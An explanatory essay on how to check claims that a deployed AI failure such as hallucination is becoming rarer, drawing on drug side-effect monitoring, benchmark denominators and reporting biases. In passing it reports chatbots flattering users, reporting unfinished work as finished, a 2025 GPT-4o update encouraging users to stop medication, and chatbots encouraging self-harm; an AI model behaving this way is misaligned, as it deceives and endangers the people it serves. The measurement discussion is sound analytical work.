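# How to verify that a failure in a deployed AI system is becoming rarer

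## What a claim of decline asserts and what could support it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Some chatbots flatter their users or report unfinished work as finished, and nearly all hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Companies try to reduce these failures and often announce that they have. Checking such an announcement is a measurement problem. Medicines regulators have long worked on a similar one, because reports of a drug's side effects can fall while the drug stays just as risky.

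Suppose a colleague says that ChatGPT invents far fewer facts than it did in the spring. She may only mean that she catches it less often, or she may have read OpenAI's latest figures. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, its new model for paying subscribers, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was retiring. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the new free model, the figure was 62%. Both figures come from an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions. In the technical document for the same release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its factual error rates "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in ordinary use. The colleague's claim is about ordinary use, so it could be false even if every figure in the announcement is correct.

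A failure mode is a defined kind of wrong behaviour by an AI system, such as inventing a citation. An exposure is one opportunity for that failure to occur. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of exposures, for a stated system, population and period. Live traffic means the real conversations and tasks that users bring to a deployed system. A grader is a person or model that labels each output as a failure or not. The colleague's remark is true if the failure rate for invented facts in live traffic is lower now than it was in the spring.

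One can count exposures in claims, responses, conversations, tasks or users, and the choice affects the size of the measured decline. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the 2025 release of GPT-5, compares the standard version of that model with its predecessor, GPT-4o. The share of claims that were incorrect fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a drop of about a quarter. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a drop of 44%. The second drop may be larger partly because it covers only major errors. But the newer model also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8), and a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to include an incorrect one.

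### From failures to reports

People outside the company cannot see the failure rate in live traffic. What reaches them is complaints, screenshots and news stories, most of which begin as spontaneous reports: somebody noticed a suspected failure and chose to tell others. Four quantities determine how many such reports to expect:

expected reports = exposures × failure rate × chance of noticing a failure × chance of reporting a noticed failure

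The first two terms multiply to give the number of actual failures. Multiplying by the third gives the number that somebody noticed, and multiplying by the fourth gives the number that somebody reported. Each chance is an average over the failures concerned, and the result is called "expected" because real counts vary randomly around it. Complaints about answers that were correct add to this total. Apart from those complaints, the identity holds by definition for any system and any failure mode.

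In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives a million answers a month, and 2% of them contain an invented fact. Users notice one in ten of these and report one in twenty of those they notice. A year later, use has doubled and the failure rate has not changed, but users are 20% less likely to notice an invented fact and 70% less likely to report one they notice.

| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
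|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures (answers) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Actual failures | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
| Chance of noticing | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Chance of reporting | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Expected reports | 100 | 48 | 0.48 |

Reports have fallen to 0.48 of their old level while the number of failures has doubled. Adjusting for growth makes the apparent improvement even larger, because reports per answer have fallen to 0.24 of their old level. An analyst who corrects only for exposure will therefore announce a 76% improvement in a system that has not improved. To recover the failure rate from a count of reports, one has to know or hold constant all three of the other terms.

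People could notice a smaller share of failures because they check less when a product is usually right and always fluent. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), techniques that ground answers in documents have begun to improve accuracy, but using a chatbot still encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct. People could also report a smaller share of the failures they notice, simply because a familiar fault is no longer worth a post. Reports of drug side effects often fade for reasons unrelated to risk. Either share can also rise. For example, a scandal can multiply complaints about a failure that is becoming less frequent.

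Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that raw incident counts mix together the propensity to report, the scale of deployment and the frequency of harm per exposure. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name the same three factors and then examine self-driving cars in California, where companies that test on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. They compared these collision reports with incidents in a public database that draws on news stories, and found that the two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The number of news-reported incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles drifted down, but that decline was small enough to be chance (p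 = 0.274). Even with reliable mileage data, a sparse count may not show whether incidents are becoming rarer.

### User impressions, company figures and test scores

People who argue about whether a failure is becoming rarer mostly cite one of three kinds of evidence: users' experiences, the company's measurements of live traffic, or models' test scores. Each provides information about different terms of the identity.

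A user's impression comes from the failures they noticed in their own work. A collection of complaints from many users gives only the left-hand side of the identity. About a month after GPT-5 came out, Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* described a Reddit user who found the model giving "wrong information on basic facts over half the time", and who realised that they might have missed other errors without fact-checking. OpenAI's own chart put the error rate at 9.6% of claims for the standard version. The two figures are compatible, because one person's questions can be much harder for the model than the average question, and a person who has started to check will notice more errors than one who has not.

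Impressions are much better at revealing that a failure exists. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release, but users complained loudly online, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. The paper also notes that this failure was unusually easy to turn into a popular post, and that social media cannot establish how common a problem is without data on usage.

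A company's logs count exposures directly, and grading a sample of logged outputs gives an estimate of the failure rate, whether or not any user noticed a failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They applied fixed graders for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, for one kind, measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in live traffic, which user complaints alone could not have shown. The rate covers only part of the traffic, because the researchers excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Any mistakes the grader makes also affect the rate. In principle, a company could also check how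 many of the failures its grader found had drawn a user complaint, which would estimate the probability that a user both notices and reports a failure.

In a test, the tester decides how many prompts to run and a grader inspects every answer, so exposures are known exactly and the last two terms drop out. The result is a failure rate for the test prompts only. For its August release, OpenAI ran its models on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged for errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by about 30% on the other two sets. Luna's improvement was thus about twice as large on one set as on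 the others, so its improvement in live traffic depends on what people ask.

Some test results do not measure change over time. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, says benchmarks show that Google's model is the "least likely to hallucinate". This ranks the model against its rivals, and the ranking could still hold if all of them had become worse since last year.

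Estimates that look independent of company tests can still depend on them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations American users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The total rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of failures grew by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers based the growth in conversations on published user numbers and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. However, they based the fall in the failure rate entirely on OpenAI's results on conversations it had described as challenging, which they extended to ordinary conversations and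 to other companies' chatbots. They rate their confidence as medium, and their model gives a 58.6% probability that the failure rate is falling while the number of conversations rises.

### How drug safety monitoring works, and how far the comparison goes

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it in controlled trials, which assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The researchers know how many people took the drug and follow all of them. But trials include far fewer people than will eventually use the drug. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and it causes a serious harm in one person out of 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trials will suffer it. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that because harmful events are so scarce in the data, any inaccuracy in interpreting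 them can affect the conclusion more. After approval, therefore, regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect a side effect. These reports can concern anyone who uses the drug, so rare harms do appear among them. But reporting is voluntary, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug or how many were harmed without reporting it.

For that reason a cluster of reports is usually only the start of an investigation. Researchers then turn to a defined population, such as all the patients in a set of medical records, where they can count both the people who took the drug and the people who had the event, and compare them with similar patients who took something else. Known denominators do not remove every problem. Hammad and colleagues give the example of antidepressants, which doctors prescribe to people with severe depression. Suicidal thoughts can look like an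 effect of the drug when the depression led to both the prescription and the thoughts. They also describe detection bias, in which doctors watch one group more closely and so find more events in it, even when the two groups are equally at risk.

Much of this applies to AI. Tests before release are too few and too unlike real use to reveal rare failures, complaints arrive once millions of people are using the system, and only a study with a denominator can measure a rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes adverse event reporting in medicine and other fields as a model for monitoring AI after release. But the systems for collecting reports are far less developed for AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 only the European Union and a few American states had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and that these laws cover only narrow classes of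 systems or harms, which would not include an ordinary invented citation.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on the product itself. A drug is the same molecule for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). By 6 August the company had updated the model twice and was replacing it. A study of the kind drug regulators commission could easily take longer than the model lasts. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models make that comparison less clear.

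Unlike a drug, a chatbot also has no approved uses or doses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), the Japanese version of its August announcement, says that a billion people use ChatGPT each week, for purposes ranging from simple questions and web searches to planning, advice and complex decisions. A single failure rate for all these uses averages over activities with very different risks. It can fall because the model improved or because more people started using it for easy tasks.

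An AI company can hold the full text of nearly every conversation, whereas no drug maker has ever had a record of every dose and what followed it. The AI company can therefore apply the same grader to this month's answers and last year's without waiting for anyone to complain. This advantage removes the two terms of the identity that cause drug regulators the most trouble, but only for the company and anyone it allows to examine the logs. The logs also cover only the conversation, so they contain the wrong dose that a chatbot recommended but usually not whether anybody took it.

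## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

A colleague who says that ChatGPT invents far fewer facts than it did in the spring has left out most of what we need to check her claim. She hasn't said what counts as an invented fact, how serious it has to be, or whether she is counting claims, responses or conversations. She also hasn't said whose conversations she means, which versions of ChatGPT she is comparing, over what dates, or how big a drop "far fewer" is. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, and some can make an apparent improvement a deterioration.

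### The failure and its severity

The definition of a failure has to settle borderline cases before anyone starts counting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 86.8% of difficult prompts on a test of hateful content, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Failures appeared to have more than doubled. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text. Its rules allow such translations, but the test had counted them as failures.

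How severe a failure must be to count matters just as much. For the same release, OpenAI replayed some of its staff's coding work through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking and rated the last step of each attempt for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all of this was of low severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and nothing reached level 4. Counting every misstep would therefore show a small increase, but counting only those at level 3 and above would show no change.

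### Errors per claim and errors per response

Suppose a new model gets 1.5% of its factual claims wrong, where the old one got 2% wrong. The new model also writes longer responses, with 15 claims on average instead of 10. If every response has the average number of claims and errors occur independently of one another, then:

share of responses with at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(claims per response)

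The chance that a response contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, for the old model and 1 − 0.985^15, or 20.3%, for the new one. The error rate per claim has fallen by a quarter, but a user is more likely to get a response with an error. At these error rates, the new model does worse per response if it makes 14 or more claims. Real errors tend to cluster, because one mistake leads to another, so the true percentages would differ, but the error rate per response can still rise while the rate per claim falls.

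Something close to this happened when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors by earlier models, which are harder than ordinary use. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, as a 23% rise in the share of claims that are correct, it is impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, because the new share would exceed 100%. OpenAI probably means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. If so, by the formula above, GPT-5.5 would have to make roughly a quarter more claims per response for the per-response error rate to fall by only 3%. The year before, GPT-5 had improved more per response than per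 claim.

The right unit depends on how the answers will be used. A lawyer who pastes a whole answer into a brief needs to know how often an answer contains any error. Someone who wants to learn as much as possible may prefer the longer answers, which in the invented example contain on average about five more correct claims and only 0.025 more wrong ones.

A failure rate per turn does not show how many users are affected. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might break its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. If such turns were spread evenly, a person with 500 turns a month would have a 24% chance of getting at least one in a given month. They are surely not spread evenly, since most people never ask for abusive text.

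### A hallucination rate that leaves out the correct answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" whose denominator is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark behind it, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

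The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, so about 37% of all questions got a wrong answer.

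Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 abstains much more often than Opus 4.6. Its hallucination rate was 36%, down from 61%, while accuracy hardly changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In April 2026, the *AA-Omniscience* page listed net scores of 26 for Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. The net score and hallucination rate imply that Opus 4.7 answered about 46% of the questions correctly and about 20% incorrectly. It gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 and about half as many incorrect ones.

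The table shows the same calculation for five models on the original questions. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
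| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

The hallucination rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%. This is not a clean comparison, because GPT-5 ran at a lower effort setting and Artificial Analysis may have changed its grading model between the two tests. The two figures can move in opposite directions because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 knew more, so there were fewer of those questions, but it guessed at most of the rest. Whether OpenAI's models hallucinated less depends on whether that means they gave fewer false answers or guessed less readily when they did not know.

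Both measures were worse for Claude Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, but by different amounts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher. Wrong answers rose by less than two points as a share of all questions, and correct answers rose by about as much, so the net score, which gives the two equal weight, did not change. Fable 5 did better for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, which must include most doctors.

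A model can also get a low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark appeared.

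Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page has the newest scores, from the start of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Argon's net score was not in the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

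These figures can't be compared with those in the table to establish a trend, because the benchmark has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy and warns that most models score lower as a result, without having become worse. Fable 5.1's score rose, from 43 in September to 46.

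### The systems, the population and the period

"ChatGPT" and "Claude" are names for products whose parts change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards could pass a flagged request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests, so its score for Fable 5 partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of results. The first included the older model's answers, and the second counted every refusal as a failure. The first is closer to what a customer gets, while the second shows what Fable 5 does without help but scores a cautious refusal the same as a wrong answer.

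OpenAI's 0.056% figure for harassment errs in the opposite direction. It describes the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in actual use, where other safeguards also operate. Anyone claiming a decline therefore has to state whether the claim concerns the model or the whole product, and compare the same one before and after. They should also report the effort setting and whether the model could search the web, because a model that guesses on AA-Omniscience might look the answer up when running in ChatGPT.

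The older model in a comparison may have changed since its launch. OpenAI's system card compares GPT-5.5 with the latest versions of earlier models, whose scores can differ from those OpenAI published at launch. Multiplying the improvements announced in successive releases may therefore give a total that no direct comparison would support. The grader can also change, as when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model for AA-Omniscience and two other tests in August 2026. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but only a re-run with the new grader could establish that.

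The population is the set of exposures that the claim covers, such as all responses to free users in English, or medical questions only. If the population is vague, a shift towards easier questions can look like an improvement. The choice of starting period can also make a failure appear to decline when it hasn't. Almost any later model would look better when compared with the week in 2025 when GPT-4o's flattering update was live, even a model that flattered people more than GPT-4o did before the update. It is safest to fix the two periods being compared before looking at the data, and to make them long enough that one bad week does not decide the result.

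### Ratios, differences and totals

A 23% reduction could be a fall from 13% to 10% or from 0.13% to 0.10%. In the first case a user avoids three failures per hundred exposures, and in the second, three per ten thousand. The ratio of the two rates is useful for judging whether a fix worked, and the difference between them for judging how much the fix matters to users. A reader who knows the starting rate can calculate either from the other. It also helps to say whether the percentage refers to failures or successes, since a model that goes from 98% to 99% correct has halved its error rate but increased its accuracy by about 1%.

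All of these are rates, and a rate can fall while the number of failures grows, as in Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The total falls only if the failure rate drops by a larger factor than use grows. If the 68% reduction that OpenAI measured on its internal test for GPT-5.6 Sol carried over fully to ordinary use, a little more than three times as much use would still increase the total number of responses with errors.

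Total harm can rise even when failures become fewer, because failures differ in severity. Imagine a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a month, of which 1% contain an error, and 1% of those errors seriously hurt someone. It makes 100,000 errors a month and causes 1,000 serious harms. A year later it gives 15 million answers a month with an error rate of 0.6%, or 90,000 errors. But people now trust it with medical and legal decisions, and 2% of the errors do serious harm, or 1,800 cases. Serious harm has risen by 80%, although errors have become rarer per answer and fewer in total. A person deciding whether to rely on the next answer needs the error rate, while a health service that has to treat people who followed bad advice needs the number of serious harms.

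### A template

A complete claim fits into one long sentence:

> The share of [unit of exposure] with [failure, at a stated severity], according to [grader], fell by [difference] or [ratio], from [rate] to [rate], in [population] between [first system, settings and period] and [second system, settings and period].

With invented figures, the colleague's remark might become:

> In factual conversations of free ChatGPT users in the United States, the share of responses with at least one invented fact that could change a user's decision fell from 4.0% with GPT-5.5 Instant in the last week of May 2026 to 2.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna in the last week of August 2026, a drop of 1.4 percentage points, or 35%. The same grader assessed the responses in both weeks, and both models had web search and the product's usual safeguards on.

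## Why reports of drug side effects fall when the risk has not

Regulators have collected spontaneous reports about drugs for decades, so researchers know a good deal about how far the number of reports can diverge from the risk. In the identity from the first section, exposures are now patients or days of treatment, and failures are side effects. Every bias described here changes the chance that someone recognises a side effect or the chance that they then report it, and several make the number of reports fall.

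### Most side effects go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers search intensively for side effects in a group of patients, such as those of one hospital, and check how many of the cases they find were reported to the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

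A constant rate of under-reporting would not distort a trend. But when so few cases are reported, a small change in the unreported share changes the count a lot. If the unreported share rises from 94% to 97%, reports halve even though the number of cases is the same. Across Hazell and Shakir's middle range, the reported share varies ninefold, from 2% to 18%.

Those are differences between studies, and reporting within one country may be steadier. Even very serious reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs. What doctors know and believe about reporting may partly explain such gaps. García-Abeijon,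 Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that their earlier review found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, both of which can change from year to year.

### The rise and fall after launch

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described a pattern in British reports of side effects from a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. Reports rose after a drug's launch, peaked around the end of its second year and then declined. Other researchers named this the Weber effect and often cite it as a general law. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) points out that these researchers tend to leave out Weber's explanation that doctors had stopped reporting mild reactions. Reports of serious reactions, such as perforated ulcers, had stayed fairly constant. Official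 guidelines also gave British doctors a reason to report more at first, by asking them to watch closely for side effects during a drug's first two years.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the pattern is general, using 62 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2006 and 2010, each with at least 1,000 reports in the agency's database. On average, reports rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level for the rest of the four years. For the 42 drugs with long enough records, the researchers fitted a straight line to the counts from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth. Twenty of the lines had a statistically significant slope, and only six of those sloped downwards. Most new drugs in the American database therefore did not show a Weber effect, so it should not be the assumed explanation for a decline in reports.

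But the researchers had no figures for how many people took each drug. If use kept growing after the third quarter, a level count means fewer reports per patient, and the chance of a side effect being reported could have been falling all along. Two studies that accounted for use support their conclusion. An FDA study of four blood-pressure drugs found no Weber effect. *Reporting rates of adverse reactions to specialty care medicines* (Modgill, Dormegny and Lewis, 2020) used sales as a stand-in for exposure and found that reporting rose with sales.

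A German study, *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* (Dubrall, Reifferscheid and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite for one drug. It divided reports about children's ADHD medicines by the number of prescriptions. Lisdexamfetamine, launched in Germany in 2013, had many more reports per prescription up to 2015 than from 2016 to 2022, while prescriptions grew by about 17% a year. Reports of serious reactions per prescription also fell, which does not fit Weber's account. The rate fell close to that of methylphenidate, the long-established first choice. Doctors may have learned to use the new drug more safely, but the researchers could not rule out that doctors had just become less inclined to report.

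The German counts also changed for administrative reasons. Reports about ADHD drugs rose 1.8-fold between 2017 and 2018, and reports of non-serious reactions rose 3.2-fold. Dubrall and colleagues attribute this to European rules that made companies forward non-serious reports to the central database. Between 2020 and 2022 the total fell by about 30%, possibly because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, so the decline may have had nothing to do with ADHD drugs.

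Reports of a drug's side effects can also fall because patients switch to another drug. Belančić, Mas and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Safety Signals*, counted European reports for three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Reports for nusinersen, approved in 2017, roughly doubled each year at first and then fell by 16% a year. Reports for onasemnogene abeparvovec, approved in 2020, kept rising, but too slowly to rule out chance, and those for risdiplam, approved in 2021, more than tripled each year.

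According to the abstract, the nusinersen curve suggests "a stabilizing safety profile". The counts give little support for this, because the researchers did not know how many patients were taking each drug. They suggest that patients may have switched from nusinersen, which doctors inject into the spine, to risdiplam, which patients take by mouth. Switching alone could lower the nusinersen curve and raise the risdiplam curve. The two newer drugs had also had less time to show a decline.

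### How the effort to collect reports shapes the curve

Since October 2001, Japan has required manufacturers of most new drugs to actively collect reports of side effects for the first six months after launch. Their representatives visit hospitals and clinics every two to four weeks to ask about side effects. After six months these visits stop, and the manufacturers rely mainly on what doctors volunteer.

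*Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) examined 5,967 suspected reactions to five drugs over the drugs' first two years on the market. For three of the drugs, reports peaked within the six months of visits, much earlier than in Weber's pattern, even though shipments generally kept rising. For all five drugs, the company learned of a larger share of reactions within two weeks of their onset during the visits than in the following six months.

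For every drug, the ratio of serious to non-serious reactions reported was also higher after the visits ended. If a company receives 100 serious and 300 mild reports in one half-year and 100 of each in the next, total reports have halved and the serious share has doubled from 25% to 50%. Both changes could occur without any change in the drug's risk if doctors simply reported fewer mild cases. Someone who looked only at the total would then wrongly conclude that the drug had become safer, and someone who looked only at the serious share would wrongly conclude that it had become more dangerous.

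Matsuda and colleagues, who all worked for the manufacturer, could not separate the effect of the visits from the effect of the drugs being new, because they had no comparison drugs without visits. They also considered whether reports declined because doctors had given the new drugs to their sickest patients first. Changes in collection or reporting explain the pattern better, because the share of reports that were serious was lowest at the start, when we would expect it to be highest if the sickest patients had been treated first.

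### Warnings, publicity and the case of dabigatran

Stimulated reporting means extra reports prompted by news, warnings or lawsuits. The extra reports eventually stop, so a comparison that starts at the height of the publicity will show an improvement even if the drug is no safer. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies that found such a surge. In Italy, for instance, three of four official warnings led to more reports, and Australian reports linking a sleeping pill to sleepwalking-type behaviour and amnesia became disproportionately common after press coverage. But most of these studies concerned one drug or one class of drugs, and researchers may be more likely to study a warning that attracted a lot of attention.

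Hoffman and colleagues examined 100 drugs that had received FDA alerts. For 43 of them, they could also measure the change in reports around a sham alert date, set five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% within two quarters after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. A few drugs showed a clear surge, but the typical alert made no visible difference to the number of reports.

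One weakness of the comparison is that reports had typically been climbing before the FDA acted. This is clearest for the side effects named in the alerts. Over the longer window of four quarters, reports of those side effects rose by a median of 59% after the sham alerts and fell by 5% after the real ones, and the year after a sham alert is the year just before the real alert. The earlier rise may be partly why the FDA acted, and many of the drugs were still new and gaining users. A real alert could have prompted some extra reports that the comparison missed because the earlier rise was so steep. For the same reason, a levelling-off after a warning is poor evidence that the warning worked.

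Dabigatran is the best-documented case of reports giving a false impression. This blood thinner prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA approved it in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, which had been the standard drug for nearly 60 years. Both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding, and the main trial had found no significant difference in bleeding risk between them. Yet *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013), by the FDA officials Southworth, Reichman and Unger, describes an unusually high rate of bleeding reports in the months after approval, higher than warfarin's at the time. By the end of 2012 dabigatran had drawn 20,980 reports of all kinds, the third-highest total among the 62 drugs in the Weber study, although it was among the last to go on sale. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, news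 media suggested that the drug might be less safe in general use than in trials, and in December 2011 the FDA issued a warning about bleeding.

The agency first checked whether doctors were using the drug incorrectly and found no general sign of it. It then used Mini-Sentinel, a pilot system for querying health insurers' records. The analysts looked at people with atrial fibrillation who had started one of the two drugs and had taken neither in the previous 183 days. They counted emergency visits and hospital stays for bleeding, and they knew how many days each group had spent on its drug. The results below are from Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report*.

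| October 2010 to December 2011 | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,599 | 43,541 |
| Days at risk | 1,032,103 | 4,572,491 |
| Stomach and gut bleeds | 16 | 160 |
| Gut bleeds per 100,000 days | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Brain bleeds | 8 | 109 |
| Brain bleeds per 100,000 days | 0.8 | 2.4 |

(The brain bleeds come from a separate run with very slightly different numbers of users and days.)

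Patients on warfarin had more than twice as many gut bleeds per day of treatment as patients on dabigatran, and about three times as many brain bleeds. CardioExchange's *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (2013) quotes the officials' conclusion that dabigatran was "a salient example of stimulated reporting". Doctors had decades of experience with bleeding on warfarin and little reason to report another case, but a bleed on a new drug was worth reporting. Once dabigatran was no longer new or in the news, reports about it could have dropped a long way with no change in how often patients bled.

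The Mini-Sentinel result needed correcting too. The trade magazine MM+M (2013) reported that the officials acknowledged they had not adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients or checked detailed medical records. If doctors gave dabigatran to younger or healthier people, it would look safer than it was. Later studies of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, had different results for gut bleeding. I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014) describes one in which 9% of dabigatran users had a major bleed, compared with 5.9% of warfarin users, while brain bleeds were about a third as common on dabigatran. The FDA's own Medicare study, *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015), also found more major gut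 bleeding on dabigatran, but fewer strokes, brain bleeds and deaths.

So the early reports exaggerated the danger without being wholly wrong about it, at least for older patients.

### Iguratimod, where doctors followed every patient

A Japanese study of iguratimod, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, covered every patient who started the drug between September 2012 and April 2013, 2,747 people in all. The manufacturer had to register them as a condition of approval, and their doctors supplied safety information on each for up to 52 weeks. The company therefore knew how many people were taking the drug in any month and did not have to rely on spontaneous reports.

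In December 2012, during the study, the company and the regulator warned against combining iguratimod with warfarin. In May 2013, after a patient on both drugs died, they ruled out the combination and added a warning about liver damage. In August they added one about the stomach and gut. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* (Shibata, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2021) compared the rate of side effects before and after each warning. The rate fell by 27% after the first warning and 28% after the second. Liver reactions fell by 53% after the liver warning (95% confidence interval 3% to 77%), but gut reactions did not change after the gut warning. The researchers concluded that early warnings had worked.

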